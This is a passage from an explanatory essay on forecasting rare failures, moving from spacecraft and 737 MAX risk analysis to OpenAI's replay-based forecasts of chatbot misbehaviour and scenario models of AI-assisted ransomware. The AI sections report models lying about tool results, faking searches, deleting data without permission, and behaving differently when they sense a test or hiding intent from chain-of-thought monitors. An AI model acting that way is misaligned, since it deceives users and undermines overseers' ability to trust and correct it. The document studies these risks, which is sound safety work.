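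Engineers had noticed but underrated the dangers that caused both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. They knew that seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter. This is somewhat encouraging, because a review can reconsider a listed danger more easily than it can find a missing one. The comparison favors PRA, since it takes the known risk from a model based on 30 years of flight data. NASA's actual 1995 PRA, done after 14 years of flights, gave a risk about a third as high as the known risk that the comparison uses as its starting point.

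Older launchers had no PRAs, so Benjamin and colleagues inferred the gap between known and total risk from how the launchers' failure rates changed. For 19 launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998, 28 percent of the first five launches failed, compared with 7 percent of all launches. The total early risk was about ten times the known risk for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya family, three times for the American Atlas, and roughly equal to it for the Delta, whose designers had started from an existing missile and replaced its unreliable parts. These ratios are rough, and other analysts got quite different early failure rates from the same data.

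They used these cases to draw up a guide to how large the unknown risk is likely to be, as a multiple of the known risk.

| Type of programme | Unknown risk as a multiple of known risk | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 flights, and the risk has levelled off | 0 | Mature launchers |
| Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost | about 1 | Delta |
| Time pressure and new technology, but safety first and open management | about 2 | Shuttle, had it started with the post-*Columbia* improvements |
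| Time pressure, new technology, cost or schedule ranked at least equal to safety | about 4 | Shuttle |
| Extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety | up to 9 | Soyuz and Molniya |

The multiple then tightens the requirement that the PRA has to meet. NASA sets a safety threshold, which is the highest risk it will tolerate when a new system starts flying, and a stricter goal for later. If m is the multiple from the table,

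highest acceptable calculated risk = threshold / (1 + m)

Suppose the threshold is a 1 in 100 chance of losing the crew, and the margin for risks the PRA has missed is 4 times the risk it calculates. The calculated risk can then be no more than 1 in 500, which leaves a margin of 1 in 125. A spacecraft with a calculated risk of 1 in 200 would miss the threshold, because its total risk would be about 1 in 40. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) describes two ways to respond. Engineers can reduce the known risks, or the programme can change in ways that reduce the unknown ones and so justify a smaller margin.

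This method improves on the formula for flawed arguments because it bases the size of the correction on past programmes, whereas the risk if the analysis is wrong is usually a guess in that formula. But somebody still has to decide which row of the table fits the new programme. If the managers of the spacecraft in the example describe themselves as open, unhurried and committed to safety, the multiple drops to 1 and the same calculated risk of 1 in 200 passes. Few managers would volunteer that they rank the schedule above safety, so an outsider should choose the row.

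Multiplying also assumes that known and unknown risks rise and fall together. Benjamin and colleagues defend this by noting that many fixes are general. After *Columbia*, crews began to photograph the orbiter in flight to look for foam damage, and the photographs could also reveal damage from meteoroids. They accept that a narrow fix would not have this effect. If engineers replaced one bad valve and the calculated risk fell from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500, the formula would also cut the estimated unknown risk from 1 in 50 to 1 in 125, although the valve had nothing to do with foam. It would be safer to leave the margin unchanged after a narrow fix.

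### First flights of new rockets

In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) estimated the risk of early flights from the flight record, because a PRA usually describes a mature vehicle. They counted the first two flights of new or heavily modified launchers since 1980, and included only developers that already had at least five successes. Of 151 launches, 15 failed, which gives a risk of 1 in 10, with a 90 percent range from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7. They say the risk of an average launcher's first flight can be ten times its PRA figure for mature flights.

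They also estimated separate failure rates for engines, stage separation and other parts, so a more complicated rocket gets a higher overall rate. A hypothetical launcher with five liquid-fuel engines and two solid boosters had an estimated 13 percent chance of failure. Giving credit for parts that had flown before lowered this to about 9 percent.

To combine this with a PRA, they take a weighted average:

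p = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × pₑ

Here p₀ is the PRA's estimate, pₑ is the early-flight estimate, and f falls from 1 to 0 as the design is proven in flight. With p₀ at 1 in 100, pₑ at 13.4 percent and f at 0.12, the result is about 1 in 40. The early-flight term contributes nearly two thirds of this, even though its weight is only 12 percent.

Risk estimates can fall too quickly after successful flights. In one example, a rocket's estimated risk falls from 1 in 7 before the first flight to 1 in 75 after ten flights without a failure. The Shuttle also flew ten times without a loss, yet a reconstruction puts its risk at about 1 in 10 on each of the next 15 flights. Successful flights make it reasonable to lower an estimate, but they don't remove existing faults, such as a faulty seal. Benjamin and colleagues found that the total risk of each launcher they studied halved about every 40 flights, which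 they attribute to a policy of fixing each problem after it appeared.

### NASA's numbers for Artemis

At one flight every year or two, the Space Launch System, the rocket for NASA's Artemis missions to the Moon, would take decades to reach 40 flights. It first flew in 2022, without a crew. Before that flight, NASA put the chance of losing the Orion capsule at 1 in 125, according to KRDO. The rocket's second launch, on April 1, 2026, carried four astronauts on Artemis II, according to The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*

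NASA declined to publish a risk estimate for Artemis 2. "I wouldn't actually put a number on it," the NASA official Lori Glaze told reporters in March, according to *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, doubted that anyone understood what such figures really meant. Scientific American reported that he said new rockets had historically succeeded only about half the time, but thought NASA was in a much better position than that.

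Honeycutt puts the historical success rate for new rockets at one in two, while Cross and Vesely put it at nine in ten. Cross and Vesely counted second flights as well as first ones and left out inexperienced developers, which probably explains much of the gap. Neither figure is the risk to the crew, because Orion has an escape system that can pull it away from a failing rocket. The choice between them still matters, and a published estimate would have shown which record NASA considered relevant and given later analysts a prediction to check against the results.

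For the first two Moon landings, NASA's threshold for the risk of losing the crew is 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission, according to Spaceflight Now's account of the inspector general's March 2026 report. NASA would tolerate these levels of risk, but the calculated risk may be lower. Dezfuli and colleagues noted in 2014 that NASA had not specified how to allow for unknown risks in its thresholds, though people expected the thresholds to refer to the actual risk. The difference between calculated and actual risk is large for a lander that depends on refuelling in orbit at a scale nobody has attempted. If unknown risks add four times the calculated risk, the calculated risk must be no more than 1 in 150 to meet a threshold of 1 in 30. If NASA instead accepted a calculated risk of 1 in 30, the total would be about 1 in 6.

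### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners have a much better safety record than rockets, and their safety assessments have to justify much lower failure probabilities. The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with a new automatic system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS used one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

Boeing's safety assessment accepted this because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds. On that assumption, Boeing classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic". The usual certification guidance allows a major failure up to once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one up to once in a billion, so the assumption about pilots' behaviour relaxed the requirement by a factor of 10,000.

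Boeing had tested the assumption in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the tests had moved the tail as MCAS would without simulating the sensor failure that would trigger it. In a real failure, the crew would also face a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. A congressional investigation later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

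On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The crew lost control and all 189 people on board died. Nine days later the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, ordered airlines to add instructions for this kind of failure to their flight manuals.

In December 2018, an FAA risk model forecast about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change MCAS, even assuming that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after MCAS pushed its nose down, killing 157 people. The crew had cut power to the system's motor, as instructed, but they were flying too fast to raise the nose by hand, and they switched the power back on. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later and did not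 clear it to fly again until November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors.

The forecast of 15 crashes, though alarming, implied little danger in the short term. If 5,000 aircraft each fly for 30 years, 15 crashes is one per 10,000 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 were in service that winter, so the three months between the analysis and the second crash amounted to about 100 aircraft-years. At that rate, the chance of a crash in those months would have been about 1 percent. This makes the decision to wait for new software easier to understand, though it depended on the model having correct assumptions about the pilots.

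The FAA already had reason to doubt that part of the model. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. One of the two crews known to have faced the fault had therefore crashed. Two crews are a very small sample, and neither had seen the new instructions, but a failure rate of one in two was at least worth a sensitivity run. Using that rate instead of one in 100 raises the forecast from 15 crashes to 750, and the chance of a crash in those three months from 1 percent to about 39 percent.

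## Forecasting AI misbehaviour by replaying real conversations

The FAA could check its assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS against the experience of only two crews. The developer of a popular chatbot has far more data. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a vast number of recorded conversations with its earlier models, and most people will ask the next model for much the same things. In June 2026 its researchers published the details of deployment simulation, their method of replaying these conversations through an unreleased model.

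Ordinary safety tests don't produce a forecast that anyone can check against real use. Most use prompts that people wrote or picked from real conversations because they tend to make models misbehave. A model that fails 5 percent of these prompts might misbehave in one real conversation in a thousand or one in a million, depending on how often users send similar prompts.

### How a replay becomes a forecast

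In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) start with a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, stripped of identifying information. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages, and the unreleased model writes the next reply. An automated audit then searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the researchers add any important ones to the list they track.

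For each kind of misbehaviour on the list, the researchers set a grading prompt, which another AI model uses to label every reply. If the grader flags 20 replies out of 200,000, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model.

The replay stops after one reply because the recorded user was talking to a different model and cannot react to the new one. The team also tried simulating several turns, but this did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

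Fixing the graders in advance stops anyone from adjusting them until the forecast fits, much as the Halden organisers kept analysts from seeing the crews' results. But if a grader misses half of a model's lies, the forecast and the measured rate will both be half the true rate and will still match, so the comparison tests only the simulation. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier safety reports, but graders for deception often rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may leave steps out of this reasoning or learn to hide their intent.

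### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

In the main test, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment and extremist material, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The team also made retrospective forecasts for earlier releases. In total, it analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

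The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before any member looked at the real rates. The team therefore made its final forecasts without knowing the outcomes, but they depended on a change it made when the model was already in use. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two mistakes in the rival forecasts, and both corrections made its own method look worse by comparison.

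One alternative to the simulation was OpenAI's existing test set, Challenging Prompts, which covers only disallowed content and consists of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Across three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

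This is a real advantage, but the sample is small. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties, all on extremist content, where no model had failed any of the test prompts and the tests therefore could not predict a direction. Apart from those ties, the two methods disagreed only twice. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times.

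The other rival was the forecast that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study. The table shows some of the results, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 89 | 92 | 110 |
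| Stating made-up facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as its predecessor, which the no-change forecast could not do. But its forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search.

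To compare the methods overall, the team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real count. If the forecast rate is p, and the grader flags K of N real replies, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

and lower is better. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the no-change forecast. This average depends heavily on the most common kinds of misbehaviour. Without the made-up facts, the simulation would have come out ahead.

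OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. For GPT-5.4, the paper's figures give about the same median error for the no-change forecast. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, but the rates run from about one to several hundred per 100,000, so any forecast that gets their rough sizes right will correlate strongly with them.

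OpenAI puts more weight on the categories that changed most. The simulation came closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less. Large changes do matter most for safety, but dividing the categories this way favours the simulation, because a no-change forecast is bound to do badly wherever the rate changed a lot. A developer also can't divide them this way before a release, when only the predicted changes are known. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The real rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them and rose in the other three, where the simulation had predicted a fall.

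All five forecasts that were wrong by more than a factor of two were too low. A developer could therefore assume that the forecasts are more likely to understate a problem than to exaggerate it, at least until a later release shows otherwise.

The simulation did better at forecasting direction partly because those forecasts compare a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so errors common to both tend to cancel. Siu and colleagues make the same argument about two estimates from the same reactor model.

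The evidence that the audit can find new kinds of misbehaviour comes from a single case. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new, and the team concluded that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred more than about three times per 100,000. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases on average, and the chance of fewer than ten would be about 0.5 percent. But the calculation assumes that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times or more. Calculator hacking was common in GPT-5.1, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would notice something that appeared ten times in 700,000 conversations.

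### Measuring the error in the simulation itself

A forecast can fail because people start having different conversations, or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the team could separate the two by replaying the model's own conversations. If A is the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, B is the rate from replaying GPT-5.4's conversations, and R is the real rate, then

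A/R = (A/B) × (B/R)

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of the change in conversations, because both of its rates come from the same model and simulated environment. The second measures the error from the simulated environment, because both of its rates come from the same model and kind of conversation. Suppose the forecast rate is 10, replaying the model's own conversations gives 12, and the real rate is 36. The change in conversations then made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.2, and the simulated environment made it too low by a further factor of 3.

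The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. Since the calculator-hacking forecast was 21 times too low, the environment must have lowered it by a factor of at least eight.

This is model-form error, and replaying more conversations would not have removed it. Ten times as many would have made the forecast for calculator hacking more precise, but it would still have been around 1.7 per 100,000, when the real rate was 35 per 100,000. An analyst who leaves a reactor's shared fuel tank out of a risk model makes the same kind of error. OpenAI can measure the error after every release, but the reactor analyst rarely can, because there are too few accidents.

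In principle, OpenAI could use this measurement to correct the next forecast, as Kennedy and O'Hagan's method corrects a model of coolant temperatures. This works only if the error stays about the same from one release to the next. Williams and colleagues suspect that the error arose mainly because they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and they say they have since fixed this. If so, a correction based on GPT-5.4 would be out of date, and the GPT-5.4 results cannot show how well the fix works.

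The conversations also change. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with the same model than it changed when a new model replaced the old one. Changes to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain some of this variation. The team sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but later concluded that sampling from the most recent weeks might have worked better.

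These tests also cover only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. They leave out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and programs that call the model directly. A good forecast for ordinary chats is weak evidence about how a model will behave when a company has connected it to its payment system.

### Whether a model can tell a replay from real use

The crews at Halden knew they were in a simulator. AI models can often detect a test too, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave better than they would with real users. Replayed conversations should give fewer clues than invented ones because real people wrote them.

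Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. They also used AI monitors to search the model's chain of thought for statements that someone was testing its alignment and, separately, for any reasoning about how people might grade or monitor it.

| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Purpose-built tests |
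|---|---|---|---|
| Model classifies transcript as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% (alignment tests) |
| Model reasons about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

Replays were far closer to real use than any purpose-built test, and they produced slightly less evaluation awareness than real conversations. A reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that failing tools and other surprises make a model suspect a test, and that replays scored lower because they contained fewer of them. If so, the low figure is partly due to a flaw in the simulation.

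A forecast can be wrong even when levels of awareness are similar. GPT-5.4's forecast for calculator hacking came from the same kind of replay and was still 21 times too low. The finding of similar awareness removes one reason to distrust the method, but only for the models tested.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replays are harder when a model acts as an agent, running commands and editing files, because each step depends on the state of a computer system at the time. Running an unreleased model on the live system could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second AI model simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, the second model writes what the computer would have returned.

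Researchers replayed about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to GPT-5.4 to simulate the next model, GPT-5.5. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6 percent of the time. Its error rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the tool simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might find differences that this one missed. In a separate check, replaying GPT-5.4's own tasks produced rates of misbehaviour similar to the real ones.

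OpenAI used the method again before releasing a more capable model in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that release, describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks through both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor rated misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 covers actions such as deleting stored data without permission. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 and Sol received 73. Neither received any at level 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader plan against the user's or developer's wishes. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of level 4 actions could still be as high as about one task in 18,000.

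The gap between 34 and 73 is too large to be due to chance. But errors cancel in a comparison only if they affect both models alike, and evaluation awareness did not. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original records, which came from several models. The simulated tools were also less convincing than before, fooling the judge 42.6 percent of the time.

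OpenAI repeated the comparison using only tasks in which neither model had shown signs of awareness, and Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags at level 3. This helps, but it excludes only awareness that a model writes down. The same report found that Astra's chain of thought had become a less reliable guide to its misbehaviour, and that Astra controlled what it wrote there better than Sol did. Astra's awareness rate of 9.6 percent is still well below the 41 to 51 percent that Apollo Research found in purpose-built tests of the model. Replays still seem less recognisable than other tests, but the near-perfect match for GPT-5.2 did not carry over to a more capable model doing a different kind of work.

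The report on Astra compares one simulation with another. OpenAI presents the result as an extra signal about risk inside the company rather than a direct measure of safety for outside users. Comparing the simulated rates with Astra's real ones, as the team did for GPT-5.4, would be a stronger test.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay private ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. People contributed them in return for free access to older OpenAI models. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64 percent of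 the time, modestly better than guessing.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the analysis to five models and found that 95 percent of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. However, for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. People in 2023 mostly had short chats, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they provide little evidence about how an agent behaves after an hour of work.

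Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to judge the replies. Eleven of the models had also been tested with Petri, a tool that Anthropic developed to test models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two methods ranked those models in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high, or that both methods may mainly measure common faults such as making things up. They do not know which explanation is right, and the second would make the agreement much less useful for judging severe risks.

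The Petri comparison does not replicate the forecasts, since it involves no real rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI's researchers carried out all the checks against ChatGPT traffic described here. An outside team could apply the method to public data without help, but it would need access to private conversations to check its forecasts.

### Misbehaviour too rare to appear in a sample

Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations. The chance of seeing this at least once in a sample of 1.3 million conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,300,000, or about 12 percent. In a sample of 200,000, the size of the GPT-5.2 set, the chance is 2 percent. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends other methods for rarer risks.

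An AI model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless reply today might get a harmful one on the thousandth try. A simple count of harmful replies can miss this risk. One such method, from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), estimates the probability of a harmful reply for each prompt in a test set. It then measures how fast the highest probabilities rise as the set grows, and extends the trend to a much larger number of prompts.

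For a prompt with probability p of a harmful reply, they calculate a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores often rise along a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set.

Suppose, for example, that the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one in a million chance of a harmful reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. These chances are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so a tenfold increase in prompts shrank the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. A straight line in ψ means that each further tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by a third of its current value.

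| Number of prompts | Chance of harm from the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test prompts once would probably see no misbehaviour. The developer could still forecast that someone sending 100,000 similar prompts would find one that triggers misbehaviour about once in 60 tries.

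Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several versions of Anthropic's Claude. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, compared with 72 percent over a wider range of test sizes. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, which is safer than the 72 percent for a simpler statistical method they tried.

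Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would write one particular sentence, because that is quick to compute. In a smaller test closer to real use, the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale word. The average error in that test was only a factor of about 1.5.

The method assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not test cases where they don't. Attackers change their approach when it fails, so this assumption is doubtful for misuse. The method also assumes that the trend continues beyond the data. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 contains an odd phrase that makes the model misbehave every time. A test set of 1,000 has only a 2 percent chance of including such a prompt, and the scores of the other prompts would not reveal it. The largest extrapolation Jones and colleagues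 checked was about a thousandfold, while going from a thousand prompts to a billion is a millionfold. The engineers who applied the Crater formula to *Columbia*'s foam had trusted it at only 400 times its tested volume.

Later work has made the probabilities cheaper to estimate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal signals so that it gives harmful replies more often, then correct for the alteration. If p(x) is the original model's probability of writing reply x, q(x) is the altered model's, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, the estimate is the average of

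h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

over replies from the altered model. For example, if 200 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimated risk is 0.2/2,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. It requires access to the model's internals, which its developer has and most outsiders don't.

Angell and colleagues' results also show how much a single test can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests when they took one reply to each, but with 74 percent at least once over 10,000 tries at each request. Rewording a request without trying to trick the model could also change the risk by several orders of magnitude. Another model, Phi-4, had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic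 attitudes, but a 19 percent chance for the riskiest of 25 rewordings.

This sensitivity makes the choice of test prompts very important. Angell and colleagues used 30 percent of their 7,725 reworded requests to forecast the worst risks among the other 70 percent, and the forecasts were accurate. But this was much easier than forecasting the worst risks among a billion prompts from strangers, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and most of the original requests probably had rewordings in both.

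Williams and colleagues suggest that developers could apply these ideas to deployment simulation by replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correcting for that selection. This would help with rare failures that old conversations can trigger, but not with failures that appear only when people use an ability the old model lacked.

### Replaying fatal car crashes

Makers of driverless cars also have little data on rare events. In 2021, engineers at Waymo, a sister company of Google, published reconstructions of 72 fatal crashes that human drivers had from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran a taxi service. In each of 91 simulations, they replaced one of the vehicles in a crash with a simulated Waymo car.

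In 52 of these, the Waymo car replaced the vehicle that had started the crash, and it avoided every crash. In the other 39, it replaced a vehicle responding to someone else's mistake. It avoided 32 of those crashes and made four less severe. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit it from behind and the outcome did not change.

The road record since then is also good. By the end of January 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's researchers calculated that the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those cities.

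The two results measure different things, so the second does not confirm the first. The simulations started from crashes that human drivers had failed to avoid, so they could show how many of those crashes Waymo would prevent, but not how many new ones it might cause. Road data include the new crashes too. Suppose human drivers have ten fatal crashes over some distance, and driverless cars would avoid nine of them but cause three others. The simulations would show a 90 percent reduction in fatal crashes, but the real reduction would be 60 percent.

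The software and the cities had also changed by 2025, and most of the crashes in the road record were not fatal. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect human drivers to be involved in fewer than one death over 56.7 million miles. The record is good evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers, but it is too short to check a forecast about deaths.

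## Scenario models of catastrophic AI risk

Replaying old conversations cannot show how many criminals will use a new AI model, what they will attempt or how much damage they will do. To estimate these, some researchers have returned to the approach of the Reactor Safety Study, in which analysts describe a chain of events, estimate each link and multiply the estimates. SaferAI published one of the first systematic versions in December 2025, with nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Most cyberattacks are far from catastrophic, but they provide some data for the estimates. SaferAI has since begun applying the same method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and is pursuing a more qualitative approach for loss of control over AI.

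### How SaferAI builds a model

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Their cyber example has 560 combinations, so they keep a few that are plausible, mostly have a history and give AI something to contribute. For each one they calculate the expected harm per year:

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × harm per success

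The first two factors are separate because AI could bring in new attackers or let existing ones attack more often.

The team divides an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts hackers' methods into 14 goals, such as getting into a network or copying data out of it. An attack succeeds only if every step in the model succeeds, so the probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities for each step.

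The first set of numbers covers the case where attackers get no useful help from AI. It comes from police reports, security firms and case studies. An outside expert reviews each model. The team once tested a reviewer by falsifying three of twelve probabilities and the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. More risk assessors should try this, although three planted errors are a small test, and a wrong number is easier to spot than a missing step.

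The team then estimates how AI changes the numbers. Nobody has measured this directly, so the team uses benchmark scores as indicators. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The team ranks the tasks by difficulty and asks experts, for example, how likely a gang with full access to an AI model is to get into the network if the model can solve every task up to a given point in the ranking.

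The experts follow the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), in which they revise their private estimates after a discussion. For each estimate, they give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. It weighted them equally rather than by their scores on seed questions, which Cooke's method would use.

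One scenario required 50 estimates from each expert, took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight, SaferAI used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it asked to answer under five invented identities, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer.

Finally, Monte Carlo sampling combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which quantities depend on which. Each run draws all its values from one expert's ranges. This preserves some of the dependence between estimates, because an expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to succeed often.

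### A ransomware attack in numbers

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give one model in full. Gangs of about ten people break into medium-sized firms through unpatched software, copy their data, encrypt their computers and demand a ransom. Without AI, the nine uncertain steps have these probabilities, from getting in to encrypting the files:

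0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.064

With 10 gangs, 200 attempts each per year and $0.8 million of harm per success, the total is $102 million a year.

These inputs are rough estimates. To count the gangs, the team started from about 700 "affiliates", the criminals who rent ransomware from its developers. It assumed that about 200 were gangs of ten, that 40 percent of those gangs attacked firms of this size, that 40 percent of those both stole and encrypted data, and that 29 percent of those broke in through unpatched software. That left about nine gangs, which the team rounded to 10. Other plausible fractions gave between 1 and 40 gangs. The team calculated the number of attempts in three ways, got 150, 350 and 400, and chose 200.

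The historical record behind the 350 is ambiguous. The LockBit ransomware operation had about 2,500 victims in four years and some 190 affiliates, or roughly three victims a year per affiliate. A gang of ten would therefore have 30 or more victims a year if an affiliate is one person, but about three if an affiliate is a whole gang, which is how the model defines it elsewhere. The model implies 13, which is less than half the first figure and about four times the second.

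One comparison with outside data is reassuring. If every ransomware criminal earned as much as those in the model, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million that the firm Chainalysis counted in 2024. But this calculation uses the same guess about the number of affiliates, and ransoms make up only a fifth of the modelled harm.

The next table adds the AI estimators' most likely values for an AI model that can completely solve both benchmarks. Because the factors multiply, the last column uses logarithms to divide the increase among them, as Murray and colleagues do.

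| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 18 | 33% |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 250 | 13% |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 14% | 44% |
| Harm per success | $0.8 million | $0.95 million | 10% |
| Harm per year | $102 million | $599 million | |

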